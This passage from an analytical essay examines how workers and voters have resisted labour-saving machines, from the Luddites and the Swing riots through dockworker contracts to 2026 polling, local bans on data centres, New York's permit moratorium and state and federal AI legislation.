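| Replica the producer did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals |
| Replica to dub a film into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions starting from July 2027 |
| Synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Must add "significant additional value"; strict bargaining schedule and possible damages |
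| Licensing performances to train an outside company's public AI system | No duty to notify the union | Notice and discussion, with no set payment |
| Replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the actor could refuse both consent and work |

The strike clause is short but important, because every other clause depends on the actors' ability to make a studio settle. A studio that could finish a series with replicas during a strike would have much less reason to settle.

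SAG-AFTRA had also been expected to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, which would charge studios a fee equal to an actor's pay whenever they used a synthetic. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union got the bargaining procedure instead. A producer must show that the synthetic adds significant value even compared with a replica of a real actor, but the contract does not define "significant". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios.

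That may be right while synthetics save little money. A month's wait is a nuisance to a film with a crew standing by, but not much of an obstacle if the producer plans for it. Damages may exceed an actor's pay, which could make them a serious threat, but we won't know how serious until a case goes to arbitration. The clauses also bind only the companies that signed them, so someone who makes a film with no union members can ignore them.

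### How much delay, and at whose expense

| Case | Effect on the machine | What workers kept | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway firemen, 1937 to 1972 | Little delay | Jobs until 1964, then attrition | Railroads and their customers |
| New York printers, 1963 to 1974 | About 11 years' delay | Lifetime jobs for about 1,800 | Publishers, and printers during strikes |
| East Coast dockers, from 1960 | Some delay, hard to measure | Royalties and guaranteed income | Carriers, by the ton |
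| Los Angeles and Long Beach dockers, from 2008 | Months at Pier 400, probably years elsewhere | Repair and clerical work | Terminal operators |
| East and Gulf Coast dockers, 2024 to 2030 | No full automation until 2030; about seven months or more for other disputed technology | Minimum crane staffing | Terminal operators |
| Writers and actors, 2023 to 2030 | About a month for disputed synthetics | Consent, credit and pay | Studios |

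The last column shows who paid at first. Carriers and terminal operators pass some of the cost on to the people whose goods they move. These people are too numerous, and each loses too little, to organise against it, which is partly why such arrangements can last for decades.

Employers argue that delay also hurts workers. The Pacific Maritime Association commissioned a study, co-written by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley, that found throughput 44 percent higher at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach than at the others. Between 2015 and 2021, paid union hours rose more than twice as much at the automated terminals than at the others. In their 2019 letter, the employers said that union jobs in the harbour had grown by more than 60 percent since 2002 and that average pay on the coast had risen from $107,781 to $171,110.

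The jobs figure includes at least six years before employers had the right to install robots, and trade was growing throughout. The hours figure is more interesting, but it can mislead if an efficient terminal takes business from its neighbours. Suppose two terminals each handle 100 containers a day and need an hour of labour for each container. One automates, cuts the labour to 0.7 hours per container and attracts 60 containers from the other. Its workers now put in 112 hours a day, up 12 percent, while the other terminal's workers put in 40. Total hours have fallen from 200 to 152. Whether that happened in Los Angeles depends on where the extra cargo came from, which a comparison of the terminals' hours can't show.

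Union officials also dispute the efficiency. Kesa Sten, who leads the clerks' local in the Seattle area, told Angell (2026) that automated gates let damaged containers through and that companies use automation to shift labour costs onto others in the supply chain. But she also said that one person at a gate can now do the work of five, which she called both efficient and "job erosion". She and the employers agree that the gates save labour, but not on who should benefit from that.

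John Nardi, who heads the employers' association in New York and New Jersey, told a dockworkers' union convention in 2023 that if productivity was good enough there would be "no need for automation" (Angell, 2023). That would hold only as long as workers remained competitive with the machines, which is harder under a contract that raises the top wage by 62 percent in six years.

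## Whether people who lose work to machines turn against machines

Dockworkers and printers could limit machines because their employers needed them every day. Most people who lose work to a machine don't have that power, so they have to riot, vote or persuade somebody in government. Their loss leads to a limit only if they resent it, blame the machine and want the machine restricted, and a government responds.

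Support can fall at each step in this chain. If the invented radio factory laid off 50 workers, perhaps 40 would feel wronged, 15 of those would blame the machines, and six of the 15 would want a law against them, too few for a congressman to worry about. Support can also grow, because workers who still have jobs may fear losing them and neighbours may sympathise.

### What the Luddites wanted

In 1675 weavers in Spitalfields, in London, spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. But Hobsbawm (1952) argued in *The machine breakers* that workers often wrecked machines to put pressure on an employer rather than out of hostility to the machines, a tactic he called "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered among villages and cottages could not easily organise a strike, but they could stop production by smashing the equipment.

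The first Luddites, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, were mostly bargaining in this way. They made stockings on a kind of machine that was already about 200 years old. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* lists their complaints as low piece rates, untrained workers, payment in goods instead of cash, and wide frames that employers used to make inferior stockings. They reportedly broke 60 frames in one night in March 1811. When they attacked a hosier's house that November, they destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

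In Yorkshire the Luddites were more plainly fighting a labour-saving machine. The shearing frame threatened the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand. In the spring of 1812 the croppers rid the Leeds area of most frames outside the largest mills within a fortnight, destroying some and frightening owners into disabling others.

The government took the owners' side. It sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, where the maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Local people were more sympathetic to the Luddites. Officials and employers in Nottingham set up a £2,000 reward fund, but Hobsbawm says nobody in the county denounced a Luddite.

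Hobsbawm also observed that employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other work. By the time a slump made people angry, new workers were already running the machines, and the displaced workers could only attack the machines from outside. The major outbreaks of machine-breaking came in the bad years of 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830. In 1962, Donald Michael similarly predicted that people would recognise the harm from automation only after firms had come to depend on it.

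### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The riots of 1830 to 1832 provide the best evidence on whether a machine can itself cause unrest. Labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant separating grain from its husks by hand with a flail. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times. Rioting broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on the authorities. Many threatening letters were signed "Swing", the name of an imaginary leader.

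Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales and found that the chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a known threshing machine and 13.6 percent in the rest. They had no official count of the machines, so they used agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. Their records of riots came from court papers and newspapers.

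This comparison can't show that the machines caused the riots. Some parishes might have had both for another reason, such as large farms with many poor labourers. Farmers who feared trouble might also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect.

Caprettini and Voth got round this problem by using soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay soils in England made wheat harder to grow. Clay has no obvious connection with rioting except through what farmers grew and whether they bought a machine. Parishes with more clay had also been neither calmer nor more violent before 1830. After adjusting for population, location and other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If machines explain the whole difference in riots, then each recorded machine led to:

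0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

That is implausibly many for one machine, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The likely reason is that most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had one advertised. If about one machine in nine was advertised, the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is a rough estimate but still a large effect.

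Access to other jobs made a considerable difference. In the half of the parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep animals. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because they don't use the soil method, but they fit the American experience of the 1960s, when fear of automation faded as jobs became plentiful.

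The study is convincing evidence that displacement can produce a grievance, but weaker evidence about what labourers blamed, because it counts every riot in a parish, whatever the rioters wanted. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. According to Griffin, the same crowds often demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, and in parts of Hampshire where machines were scarce they destroyed workhouses instead. In West Sussex the first threshing machine had arrived nearly 40 years before the riots, and labourers there had evidently put up with it, or at least not risen against it, until other conditions got worse.

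### Whether rioting delayed the machines

A court in Kent sentenced the first machine-breakers to only four days in jail, and labourers elsewhere took this as a sign that breaking machines was justified. Later courts were much harsher. Griffin gives totals of 1,976 cases, 644 prison sentences, 505 people transported and 19 executed.

The labourers lost in court but had some success on the farms. Griffin writes that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought these riots were probably the most effective machine-breaking of all. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, divides the machine's spread into four phases, and the faster growth in the third began only after 1835. Many farmers had put their machines aside to placate the labourers, or because their landlords told them to. Some who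 later took up machine threshing used it only for wheat and kept the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many men at once.

A delay of five to ten years in the worst-affected districts therefore seems likely, though the riots may not explain all of it. Collins links the machines' faster spread after 1835 to farms' growing demand for labour, and their still faster spread after 1850 to people leaving the countryside. While labourers were plentiful and cheap, farmers gained less by replacing them.

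Farmers also had an unusual reason to give way. Each parish supported its own poor from a local tax, so a farmer who replaced a labourer with a machine might have to help pay for the labourer's relief. Some parishes subsidised farmers who kept using the flail. In Hindon, in Wiltshire, farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates responded to the labourers' demand by advising farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reprimanded them and insisted that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property.

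Besides the threshing machine, rioters delayed the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept it out of wide use there until the late 1780s. In Lancashire people burned the first jennies too, but they soon accepted them because the growing cotton industry needed workers.

### Robots and votes

Unlike the labourers of 1830, modern workers who lose work to machines can vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) examined whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency in 2016. They compared the growth of robots across 3,108 American counties with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016.

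Nobody counts robots county by county, so Frey and colleagues estimated each area's exposure from its industries. They took the share of local workers in each industry and multiplied it by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015. If a tenth of an area's workers made cars, for example, and carmakers had added 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry would add 2 to the area's exposure. They then estimated how many percentage points Trump gained for each unit of exposure, with more and more allowance for other explanations:

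| What the estimate allows for | Gain per unit of exposure |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.0 points |
| Local unemployment, population, age, race and education | 1.0 |
| The above, plus the amount of manufacturing | 1.2 |
| The above, plus Chinese imports and jobs that are routine or easy to move abroad | 1.2 |
| The above, comparing only counties in the same state | 0.5 |
| The above, with each area's industries as they were in 1980 | 1.3 |

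Controlling for Chinese imports and offshoring barely changed the result, which suggests that trade doesn't fully explain it. Comparing counties within the same state cut the estimate by more than half. Frey and colleagues preferred the estimate based on each area's industries in 1980, because recent local events can't have altered them. But a place that made cars in 1980 may have been declining for decades, which could have affected its vote regardless of new robots. They also tried using robot growth in ten European countries to predict American exposure. With the same controls, this gave a gain of 6.8 points, but the standard error of 5.9 makes that estimate too imprecise to be of much use.

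On the preferred estimate, Trump's share rose about 0.9 points more in a county with fairly high exposure to robots (the 75th percentile) than in one with fairly low exposure (the 25th). The evidence that robots helped Trump is fairly good, but the claim that they decided the election is fragile. Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure had grown by 95 percent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the election, but her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percent of the vote. With the lower within-state estimate of 0.5 points, the same calculation switches only Michigan, and Trump still wins.

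Even if robots did decide the election, it was hardly a vote against them, since Trump barely mentioned technology and promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. Researchers have found a similar pattern in western Europe, where people more exposed to automation have been more likely to vote for radical right parties, which campaigned mainly against immigration. Industries that buy robots often face foreign competition as well, so researchers studying Europe also have to measure the two separately before they can attribute votes to either.

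Politicians have good reasons to blame imports rather than machines for lost jobs. Foreign workers can't vote, while a machine may belong to a local employer and keep the rest of the factory open. Still, at least one candidate proposed limiting machines. In an article published by the London School of Economics, Caprettini and Voth recall that Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, wanted a federal commission with power to grant or refuse firms permission to automate. His proposal would have ranked close to prohibition on the five-step scale of political limits. His run for president was short. Caprettini and Voth favoured better safety nets and alternative jobs over slowing the technology.

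### What people want when they think about automation

Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. In a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans aged 25 to 54, 35 percent gave replacement by technology as a reason they were not working, and 32 percent gave jobs going overseas. But respondents could choose several reasons, and 66 percent chose a lack of good jobs, which may have many causes.

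People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and those who fear automation may differ from others in many ways. Survey experiments deal with the second problem. Researchers give information about automation to a randomly chosen group of respondents, then ask everyone the same policy questions. Any difference beyond chance between that group and the rest must come from the information.

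Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three such studies. Respondents learned that automation threatened more jobs than trade or immigration did, but they still opposed both, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang reports in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) that the information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. Reading a few paragraphs in a survey may affect people's views less than losing a job does.

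*Misattributed blame*, a paper on attitudes to globalisation, argues that people who lose out economically often have a real economic grievance but blame globalisation when automation is responsible, and so ask for policies that do little to help them. If this is right, job losses from automation might lead to higher tariffs rather than resistance to automation, which would continue to spread.

Other experiments have found larger effects, but not always on the demand for limits. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes research in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. It also made them more interested in joining a union, but not in learning new skills or changing occupation. A government could raise taxes and redistribute more without restricting automation. A strong union, however, can bargain over the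 machines directly, as on the docks.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment in general, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. This gap probably weakens the demand for limits, since people tend to fight harder for their own jobs than for other people's. The researchers also gave some respondents scientific findings about the likely effects of automation, which eased their worries. The findings shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs, so an average across everyone could hide real changes.

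*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of a demand to hold technology back. The researchers asked separately about compensating workers and about preventing the change. Most people thought new technology at work was a good thing, and few wanted to slow it. But those who worried about technology were more likely to want it slowed, and hardly more likely to want compensation. This casts some doubt on the common assumption, shared by the 1966 automation commission, that helping displaced workers will reduce their resistance. It also conflicts with the experiment in which fear increased the demand for redistribution. The two studies used different questions and different groups of people, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

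Respondents look much more hostile to machines in the Pew survey than in this one, and the wording may be part of the reason. Pew asked about machines replacing people, while Gallego and colleagues asked about slowing the adoption of technology, which includes things that make a job easier. Factory workers seem to have drawn the same distinction around 1960, when they favoured improved machines but opposed "more automation".

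### Whether AI is easier to blame

Losing work to machines is fairly strongly linked to grievance, and grievance to some kind of political action, especially where people have nowhere else to work. The link to blaming the technology is the weakest, at least for factory robots. Among people who do blame or fear the technology, a fair number want it slowed. How the government responds depends on who has influence over it, and in 1812 and 1830 the owners had much more than the workers.

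One could argue that people who lose work to AI will be more likely to turn against it than people who lost work to factory robots, because AI is easier to identify and blame. Few voters in 2016 had seen an industrial robot or could name a company that made one. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI can open the product at home, watch it do the work and name the company that sells it. The threshing machine, which rioters delayed more effectively than any other machine, was similarly easy to identify. It stood in a barn in the same parish, everyone knew the owner, and the labourers could see whose winter work it was doing.

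The reply is plausible, but people may blame AI less than labourers blamed the threshing machine. Labourers did not use threshing machines for their own purposes, whereas many people who might lose work to AI also find it useful. *Rage Against the Machine*, a study of generative AI and policy preferences, reports an experiment in which some respondents received help from an AI system. Afterwards they did not feel more at risk, saw more benefits in AI for themselves and for society, and were less willing to limit its use. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. A short, helpful encounter with an AI system is very different from losing a job to it, so the experiment tells us more about users than about displaced workers. But users also vote, and they may greatly outnumber displaced workers.

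It can also be hard to tell who has lost work to AI. If a firm stops hiring junior staff, the people it would have hired never learn that they lost anything, as Michael pointed out about automation in 1962. A firm may also lay people off in a recession and cite AI. Those workers may then blame AI for losses it did not cause, much as many labour experts blamed automation during the slump of 1961, and even mistaken blame can lead people to demand limits.

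## Opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026 and what it has changed

In November 2026, voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, and sided with opponents of building in 40 of them. But when a polling firm asked people what had driven their vote in that month's elections, AI came last, at 1 percent. Mills (2026) reports both results in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

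The term "backlash" covers public opinion, how much that opinion affects votes, organised pressure and binding decisions, and one of these can be strong while another is weak. In the early 1960s many people disliked automation, but almost no binding limits followed. Some binding limits exist in 2026, but most apply to buildings and hardly any to the use of AI at work.

### What Americans tell pollsters

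In late September 2026, the AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

About eight in ten adults also thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who could already picture self-driving trucks running the interstate around the clock. Because respondents judged each aim separately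 and could endorse all of them, the poll doesn't show how many would protect workers if that meant higher prices or slower growth.

The wording of poll questions greatly affects how much opposition to AI they find, as it did when pollsters asked factory workers about automation around 1960. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. The Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one, while 37 percent said equally both. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said more harm while 34 percent said more good, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. All five surveys found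 more negative views than positive ones, so that result is reliable, but people can make the majority look larger or smaller by choosing which question to cite.

Opinion of AI has probably worsened. The ratio was about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021. Pew has since changed the wording slightly (the earlier version defined the term and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs"), but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

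In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is fair if "risk" includes a very small one, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen.

Americans are also gloomier about AI than people in most other countries. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

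### Whether AI decided votes

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts have disagreed about AI's part in the result. Much of the disagreement comes from the questions pollsters asked.

AI ranks low when voters have to choose one issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. An NBC poll in October put AI data centres at 3 percent. Cygnal, a Republican firm, put AI at 1 percent, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, called it "literally the bottom option".

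Many more voters name AI as an issue when they can name several. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote.

These answers are compatible. If ten voters all care most about prices, and six of them also call data centres a major factor, a poll on the top issue will put data centres at zero and a poll on major factors will put them at 60 percent. Neither poll shows how many of the ten would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned data centres, and we'd need to know that to say the issue decided anything.

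Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres mattered a lot in the election. Voters worry about them mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, and more voters named the cost of living than any other issue, so some of the anger about data centres may have been counted as concern about prices. The article also reports, awkwardly for its argument, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Another possible explanation is that candidates who were already behind were more willing to try a new theme.

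The individual races don't show how much opposition to data centres affected the results. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all popular places to build. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" and won. But Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres before the election, and Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

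Neither party has much of an advantage on AI as a whole. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres, but the poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group, and covered only battleground voters. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which seems about right. The issue probably changed what candidates promised more than who won, though those promises can still matter even where both candidates made them.

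### Campaign money and local groups

The AI industry started organising for these elections early. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates of both parties. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours regulation. Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But one party lost so heavily that year that a group's record depends a lot on which party's candidates it backed.

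Local campaigners have spent far less and achieved more. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 groups opposed to data centres in 49 states, using figures from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) says local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The count for the next three months was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

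These are the best available figures on lost or late projects, but they include both developers who give up and developers who wait two months for a hearing. A project that was late in March and still late in June may appear in both quarters, so the two quarterly totals can't simply be added. The dollar values are the announced costs of whole projects, and a developer who loses one site may build on another. The figures do indicate that local opposition now reaches large projects, since the average project counted was worth well over $1 billion.

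Much of this opposition concerns the effects of data centres rather than job losses. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and other accounts add water, noise and the amount of land used. People can support AI and still oppose a data centre nearby. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), about 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Only 29 percent of them would support a data centre within ten miles of home. Among all voters, 63 percent opposed one nearby and 13 percent supported it.

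Worries about jobs also contribute indirectly to this opposition. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A factory that automates can still offer its town the remaining jobs, but a data centre offers few once it is built. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, also met young union members in Michigan who were frightened about what AI would do to their new careers. Mamo thought voters were mostly angry that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and a proposed data centre gives people with that complaint something they can vote against.

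A data centre also gives local opponents a way to block it, because it needs land, power, water and permits, and a town controls some of these. They have no similar way to stop an insurance company from replacing its clerks with AI software, since the company needs nobody's permission.

### What the 41 local measures restrict

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other industrial projects. Reason's article counted two exceptions, but it appeared the day after the election. The measures were spread over ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven.

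They differ a lot in force, as the examples in Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, show:

| Kind of decision | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio; one community each in California and Florida | Stops new data centres |
| Ban above a certain size | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Stops data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
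| Voter approval | Janesville, Wisconsin | Puts projects over $450 million to a vote |
| Refusal to open a site | Eldorado Valley, Nevada | Keeps data centres out of one area |
| Answer to an advisory question | New Jersey and parts of Illinois | Tells officials what voters want but does not bind them |

The Janesville measure applies to the site of a General Motors plant that made cars from 1919 to 2008. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, reports that a developer wants to build an 800-megawatt data-centre campus of 11 buildings there for $8 billion, or $10 million a megawatt. The project is 32 times the 25-megawatt limit in the four Ohio towns. At the same cost per megawatt, that limit would stop any data centre costing more than about $250 million. It would therefore allow a hospital's or a bank's computers but not a large AI company's.

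Earlier local votes had foreshadowed the November results. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get their approval before creating a special tax district worth more than $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In June, Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted on a permanent ban on data centres. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that the ban had an easy lead in the early count. By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures and had favoured tighter limits every time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

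These votes may not reflect national opinion, because the measures got on the ballot in places where people were already upset. Still, opposition extends well beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. CBS found that large majorities in every state with a close Senate race opposed having a data centre in their community. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that voted for restrictions.

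Courts may strike down some of the measures. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a city where business groups sued over a referendum. City officials largely agreed with the groups but said they had to hold the vote. A judge let it go ahead but warned that the measure might be invalid even if voters approved it.

### New York's pause

The broadest binding limit so far is in New York. On 4 June 2026 the state legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul instead acted alone, signing an executive order on 14 July (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

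The order stops New York's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. During the pause, another department studies how such centres affect the power grid, water and air. The pause ends once the state has set its standards, and developers who meet them can then build. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no fixed deadline. The order also exempts some data centres, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education.

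The order held up $10 billion of projects, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At Janesville's cost per megawatt, that would be about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that requests totaling nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a connection to New York's grid in May. Developers often request more connections than they will use, so nobody knows how much of that they would have built without the order.

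In WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of her press release, Hochul talks about utility bills and natural resources and praises the state's own AI research programme; she does not present the order as a move against AI. She wants data centres to pay more for their electricity or supply their own, and to lose their sales tax exemption. The state is also preparing a formula to help towns negotiate money from developers. On the five-step scale of political limits, the pause is a delay, and the policy supposed to follow it would mostly make the user pay.

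The same press release also mentions the FutureWorks Commission, a panel of experts, workers' advocates and business leaders that Hochul set up earlier in 2026 to advise on protecting workers while the state enjoys the benefits of AI. The state stopped construction to study power bills, but employers don't have to wait for the commission's findings on jobs before adopting AI. The national automation commission of 1964 also did its study without a pause in automation.

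Other states have come close to statewide limits or are still considering them. More than 300 bills on data centres reached state legislatures in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, thinks the veto helped turn campaigners towards local ballots. It says they have also proposed a statewide ban in Ohio on data centres of 25 megawatts or more. The city of Hillsboro, a technology centre near Portland, Oregon, approved its own moratorium on 27 July, according to S&P Global.

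### State laws on hiring, chatbots and driverless trucks

States have also passed laws about how people use AI, as distinct from where companies build data centers. Those in force mostly protect children, patients and job applicants, and do much less for people whose jobs AI might replace.

Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, have drawn the quickest response. Laws regulating them took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both allow the chatbots but require operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind people that they are talking to a machine. California requires the reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for office work. This is one of the few outright bans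 on using AI for a particular kind of work. Legislators defended it as protection for patients, but it also protects therapists' jobs.

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. The law does not stop employers from using AI to do work they would otherwise hire people to do.

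California Governor Gavin Newsom has vetoed several bills that would have gone further. In October 2025, the month he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed both the restriction on automated port equipment and a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed bills that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union backed those truck bills, which were about as close as a large state has come to a law that keeps people in jobs a machine can do.

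The only rule that directly addresses layoffs caused by AI is a question on New York's form for announcing a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the form has had a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation is a reason. In the first months nobody ticked it. The form gives no way to tell whether AI had not yet caused such layoffs in New York or employers preferred not to say so, since they lose nothing by leaving the box empty.

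| Decision | Step on the scale | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans on data centres, 2026 | Prohibit, in one town | Power bills, water, noise |
| New York's permit pause, 2026 | Delay | Power bills, environment |
| Voter approval in Janesville, 2026 | Attach conditions | Local control |
| Illinois ban on AI therapy, 2025 | Prohibit, for one use | Patients' safety |
| Chatbot laws in New York and California | Attach conditions | Children and suicide |
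| Illinois law on AI in employment, 2026 | Attach conditions | Discrimination |
| New York's layoff form, 2025 | Leave alone | Jobs |

### Bills in Congress and the White House position

Several proposals in Congress would do more than any of these laws, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

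The proposals differ in how much a company would have to do before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval first, roughly as drug companies do. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

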